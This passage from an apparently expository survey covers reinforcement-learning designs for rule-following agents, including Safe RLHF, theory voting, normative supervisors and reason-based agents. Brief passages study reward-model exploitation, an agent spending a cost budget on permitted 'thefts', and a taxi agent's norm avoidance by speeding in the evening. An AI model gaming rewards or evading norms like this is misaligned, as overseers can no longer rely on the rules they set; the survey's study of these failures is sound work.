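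Whether the mixture makes moral sense depends on what the cost stands for. If it stands for the noise of vacuuming outside bedrooms in the evening, vacuuming there on three evenings in ten is a reasonable compromise. If it stands for theft, the agent is allowed a quota of thefts and has an incentive to use all of it. Another drawback Skalse and colleagues mention is that the designer has to know what level of safety is possible. If every policy costs more than 0.3, the constrained problem has no solution, whereas strict priority still selects the safest policy. If the agent could easily reduce the cost to 0.01, strict priority would make it do so, but under a budget of 0.3 it has no reason to go below 0.3.

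### Budgets for language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023) is an early use of a learned multiplier on a language model, and the best known. Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for safe ones. They then trained a small language model, Alpaca, to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. The multiplier rose whenever the average was over the limit, so nobody had to choose how much harm should count. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%.

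The limit applies to an average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit is 0 and the model answers two prompts. Its very cautious answer to a cookery question gets a harm score of −3, and its answer to a question about poisons gets a 2. The average is −0.5, which is within the limit. A more recent method, from *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024), applies the limit to each prompt separately and counts only the amounts by which the model exceeds it. The cookery answer then counts as 0 and the poisons answer as 2, so training continues to reduce the harm. This is closer to how rules normally work, since following a rule especially well in one case doesn't excuse breaking it in another. However, the harm score is still a model's prediction of what people would say, and training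 can exploit its mistakes, as with any reward model.

### Letting moral theories vote

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right has a separate reward for each one. Ecoffet and Lehman pointed out that the theories may have no common scale, and proposed choosing the agent's actions by a vote among the theories, weighted by how strongly the designer believes in each.

Researchers tried two systems for combining ethical theories. In Nash voting, each theory has a limited supply of votes for a whole episode, and a separate learner for each theory works out when to use them. In variance voting, the agent rescales each theory's values so that every theory's values vary by the same amount across the available actions, then adds them up, weighting each theory by how strongly the agent believes it.

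Suppose a resident has told the care robot in confidence that she has stopped taking her heart pills. The robot can keep her secret, tell her nurse or tell her whole family. Only her health matters under one theory, and only the duty to keep secrets matters under the other.

| Action | Health | Duty | Health, rescaled | Duty, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 0 | 0 | −1.39 | 0.93 | −0.23 |
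| Tell the nurse | 8 | −2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | **0.46** |
| Tell the family | 10 | −10 | 0.93 | −1.39 | −0.23 |

The agent rescales each theory's values by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The robot then tells the nurse as long as its belief in the health theory is between 20% and 80%. Multiplying all of the duty theory's values by a thousand doesn't change this, so the theories don't need a common scale.

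A robot that followed only the more credible theory would never tell the nurse, because neither theory ranks that option first. Ecoffet and Lehman found a similar weakness in Nash voting. In a version of the trolley problem with a compromise option, Nash voting did not choose the compromise, while variance voting chose it at intermediate levels of belief.

But variance voting can be sensitive to options that nobody would choose. Suppose the robot could also pin the news to the noticeboard, which is worth 10 for her health and −100 for duty. The duty theory's values then vary so much that rescaling almost removes the differences between its other three options. If the robot believes equally in both theories, telling the family gets an average of 0.58 and telling the nurse gets 0.43. The robot therefore tells the family only because a much worse option was available. Ecoffet and Lehman average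 the variation over many situations, which would reduce this effect but not remove it. Rescaling also assumes that each theory has the same amount at stake overall, just as putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 assumed that each person did.

### A supervisor that knows the rules

All of these methods still require somebody to determine when the agent has broken a rule. This is easy for a simple ban on speeding, but many rules refer to one another. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a driver who mustn't proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To apply this, a car needs the ban, the exception, a definition of "proceeding" that includes turning right, and a definition of "safe", such as having nothing within one metre.

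The paper uses a normative supervisor, a program separate from the learning agent. At each step, the supervisor translates the agent's situation into logical statements, adds the rules and definitions, and runs a theorem prover to find which actions the rules forbid. The logic is defeasible, so an exception can override a general rule. During training, the supervisor can report violations so that the agent learns to avoid them. When the agent is in use, the supervisor can block forbidden actions, and if every action is forbidden, it allows only those that break the rules least.

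The experiments compared these two uses in a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost. Agents trained with strict priority behaved identically to those trained with a weighted sum, so the table shows them together.

| Supervisor reports violations in training | Supervisor blocks actions in the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
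| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Blocking alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but made him much worse at the game, because his learned strategy relied on moves he could no longer make. The paper compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that a private road is closed, and then has to turn back. Training alone allowed some violations that Pac-Man could have avoided. Using both worked best. Pac-Man ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when he ran into it just as he ate the capsule that scares the ghosts.

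Keeping the rules in a separate program also makes them easier to change. When the researcher added explicit permission to eat the ghost and retrained the agent, it went back to eating as many ghosts as an agent with no rule. However, the agent can only learn to follow a rule if it can perceive the differences the rule depends on. In the larger maze, the same permission applied only to blue ghosts, and at first it had no effect because the agent's description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. Once the description included colour, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones.

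Alcaraz replaces the theorem prover with a simulated debate, which suits rules that several parties want to influence. In the taxi example, the ban on stopping in the road applies by default. The taxi company's side argues that taxis are an exception, and the police's side argues that the exception doesn't apply if there is a parking spot nearby. The ban stands if all the arguments against it are defeated. Agents trained this way learned to avoid violations and earned 77 out of a possible 79 in the first taxi test. In a second test, the agent learned that it could speed legally if it waited until evening. This is norm avoidance, which needs further remedies.

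### A norm as a condition on the whole plan

The supervisor judges one action at a time, but some norms concern the likely results of a whole plan. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, express such norms as logical formulas with probabilities and keep the agent's mission in the reward. For example, a formula can require the agent to have at least an 85% chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The "deontic" constraints in the title are conditions that come from an obligation, a permission or a prohibition.

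Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one by one. In each state, it calculates how likely the norm is to be satisfied after each available action and discards the actions for which this probability is too low. It then switches to the remaining action with the highest return if that improves the policy. It stops when no single change improves the policy.

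The researchers tested the method on two small problems with two norms each. On the problem with four states, it found the best policy for both norms. On the problem with six states, it stopped before finding the best policy for either norm, probably because it changes the policy at only one state at a time. For example, if a robot could save time only by changing its route at two junctions at once, the method would never find the faster route. Trying permitted actions at random helped, but the method still found the best policy for the hazard norm in at most 42 of 100 runs.

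The algorithm also has a more basic gap, at least as the paper states it. It calculates the effect of each action assuming the agent will then return to its old policy. Suppose a robot must have at least a 90% chance of eventually delivering some medicine, and it earns a small reward for every step it spends tidying the kitchen. Tidying for one step and then delivering satisfies the norm and earns more than delivering immediately, so the algorithm makes "tidy" the robot's policy for the kitchen. The robot then tidies forever and never delivers the medicine. The algorithm doesn't switch back, because that would lower the return. Makarova and Abbas prove that their algorithm always keeps to the norm, but their proof misses this case. Checking the whole new policy before adopting it would solve the problem.

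### Agents that act on reasons

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) lets the agent learn its rules from correction. The agent stores moral reasons as rules that link a fact to an obligation, along with an order of priority. In the test world, the agent has to cross a narrow bridge over a river to deliver a package. Its rules include "if somebody is in the water, rescue them" and "if somebody is on the bridge, don't push them off".

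At each step, the agent looks for facts that trigger its rules. If no available action satisfies all the resulting obligations, it keeps the one with the highest priority, or picks one at random if it hasn't ranked them yet. When it is obliged to achieve something, such as a rescue, the agent switches to a neural network trained only for that. An obligation to avoid something filters out risky actions, and the agent can otherwise carry on with its delivery.

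A "moral judge", who could be a person or a panel, watches the agent and steps in when it does wrong. The judge names the obligation the agent should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it. The agent adds this rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it acted on. In the experiments, the judge was a simple program that taught the agent to put rescuing first.

Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum, and used the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to find the weight. Each agent completed 1,000 episodes.

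| | Reason-based agent | Weighted-sum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which somebody fell or was pushed in | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The weighted-sum agent did better. It had learned that it could wait one step for somebody to leave the bridge and still reach the drowning person in time, so it never had to push anyone. It had also learned where people fell in and went there in advance. The reason-based agent pushed somebody in all 44 cases where its obligations conflicted, because its order of priority doesn't depend on how urgent a rescue is or how likely a push is to do harm.

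The problem was worse when these risks varied. In 1,000 trials that began with a conflict, each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the other person in. When the drowning person had a 10% chance of going under at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues and pushed people in 456 times. At 30%, it completed 413 rescues and pushed people in 450 times. Dargasz defends the priority on the grounds that the judge didn't know the probabilities. That is a fair defence of the priority at the start, but not of keeping it once these results are known.

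The weighted-sum agent's success depended on details of one small world, such as exactly how long people could stay afloat. Dargasz argues that reasons carry over better to new situations, but the evidence is mixed. When the dangerous spot moved, the reason-based agent went to the old place and rescued people in only 99 of the 396 episodes where somebody needed help, so it too had learned where people usually fell in. However, its duty to rescue them was unchanged, and retraining only the network responsible for rescues fixed the problem. The weighted-sum agent would have needed a new weight and complete retraining.

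However, the parts aren't fully independent. When the agent trained without the filter, it learned to deliver packages over a bridge that somebody was blocking. When the filter was turned on after that training, the agent kept trying to enter the same bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 episodes. After training with the filter, it used another bridge and delivered every package. Similarly, the Pac-Man agent played best when the supervisor was active during both training and play.

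The agent can also identify the right duty and still carry it out in a way the judge disapproves of. According to the judge, the agent should have rescued whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network was rewarded only once everyone was out of the water, so it started with whoever was nearest. Each duty therefore still needs a well-designed reward, though this is easier than designing one for all of morality.

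### Who makes the final choice

Each of these designs replaces the rule weight with something else a person has to set: an order of priority, a tolerance, a budget, a probability, or the judge's opinions. These can be easier to justify than a weight, but choosing them still involves a moral judgment. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive probability thresholds from studies of how often components fail. Such a study can show that 85% is achievable without showing whether it is acceptable.

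Fixed priorities also ignore circumstances, as Knoks and Slavkovik objected. In another of Dargasz's tests, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent could go straight to them, or take a slightly longer route and deliver its package on the way. Both the reason-based agent and the weighted-sum agent went straight to the person. Dargasz suggests the detour was probably permissible, and most people would agree if the person was comfortable and the package was insulin. A designer could add a rule for cases like this, but no list of rules will cover them all.

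*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) makes this a general objection to written rules, calling them brittle when a situation is ambiguous or changes over time. The supervisor's logic can also treat a lesser violation the same as a worse one. Suppose a robot ought to knock before entering a bedroom, and ought to apologise if it enters without knocking. If its options are to knock, to walk in and apologise, or to walk in silently, the supervisor permits only knocking and penalises the other two equally. The paper acknowledges this and suggests penalties of different sizes for different violations, which would again require deciding how large each penalty should be.

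Ghasemi and Crowley would rather train agents to have virtues, meaning stable habits that persist when incentives change. They suggest measuring how much of a good habit remains after such a change. If an agent keeps 90% of its promises in training and 45% after the reward for honesty disappears, it has retained half of the habit. This test is useful for any design. But one of the training methods they recommend subtracts a penalty when the agent departs from a virtuous example, and someone has to choose the penalty's weight. They also ask whether ethical guidance can avoid being reduced to a single scalar reward.

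A single reward can often produce the same behavior as separate goals, interests and rules, because a designer who knows what the agent should do in each state can reward exactly that. But some of the designs in this section are harder to reduce to one reward. An agent that prefers a 30/70 mixture of two actions to either action alone violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and an agent that puts a rule strictly first may violate continuity. Critics of scalar rewards are therefore right, in the formal sense, that a single number can't represent everything a designer might want. Whether a designer should want these agents is less clear, since the first deliberately does wrong some of the time and the second may never leave its charger, to avoid any risk of breaking the rule.

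The stronger practical argument for separate rewards is that people can see the options before they choose. An algorithm can compute several policies, and the managers and residents of a care home can then compare, for example, fast deliveries with three collisions in a thousand and slow ones with two. Ghasemi and Crowley object that the Pareto front doesn't determine which policy to use, but it is only meant to show the options. A more serious difficulty is how the people affected would decide. Vamplew and colleagues suggest consultation or a vote, but warn that this takes time and that voting systems have known problems. A utility function agreed in advance would be quicker, but it might reflect only the average view and neglect minorities.

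Most current algorithms are also efficient for only a few objectives, and most research uses between two and four. One widely used psychological theory lists ten basic human values, and giving each resident a separate objective could require dozens. For large language models, one proposed shortcut is to train a separate copy of the model for each objective and then blend the copies using a set of weights, which requires the user to decide how much each objective should count.
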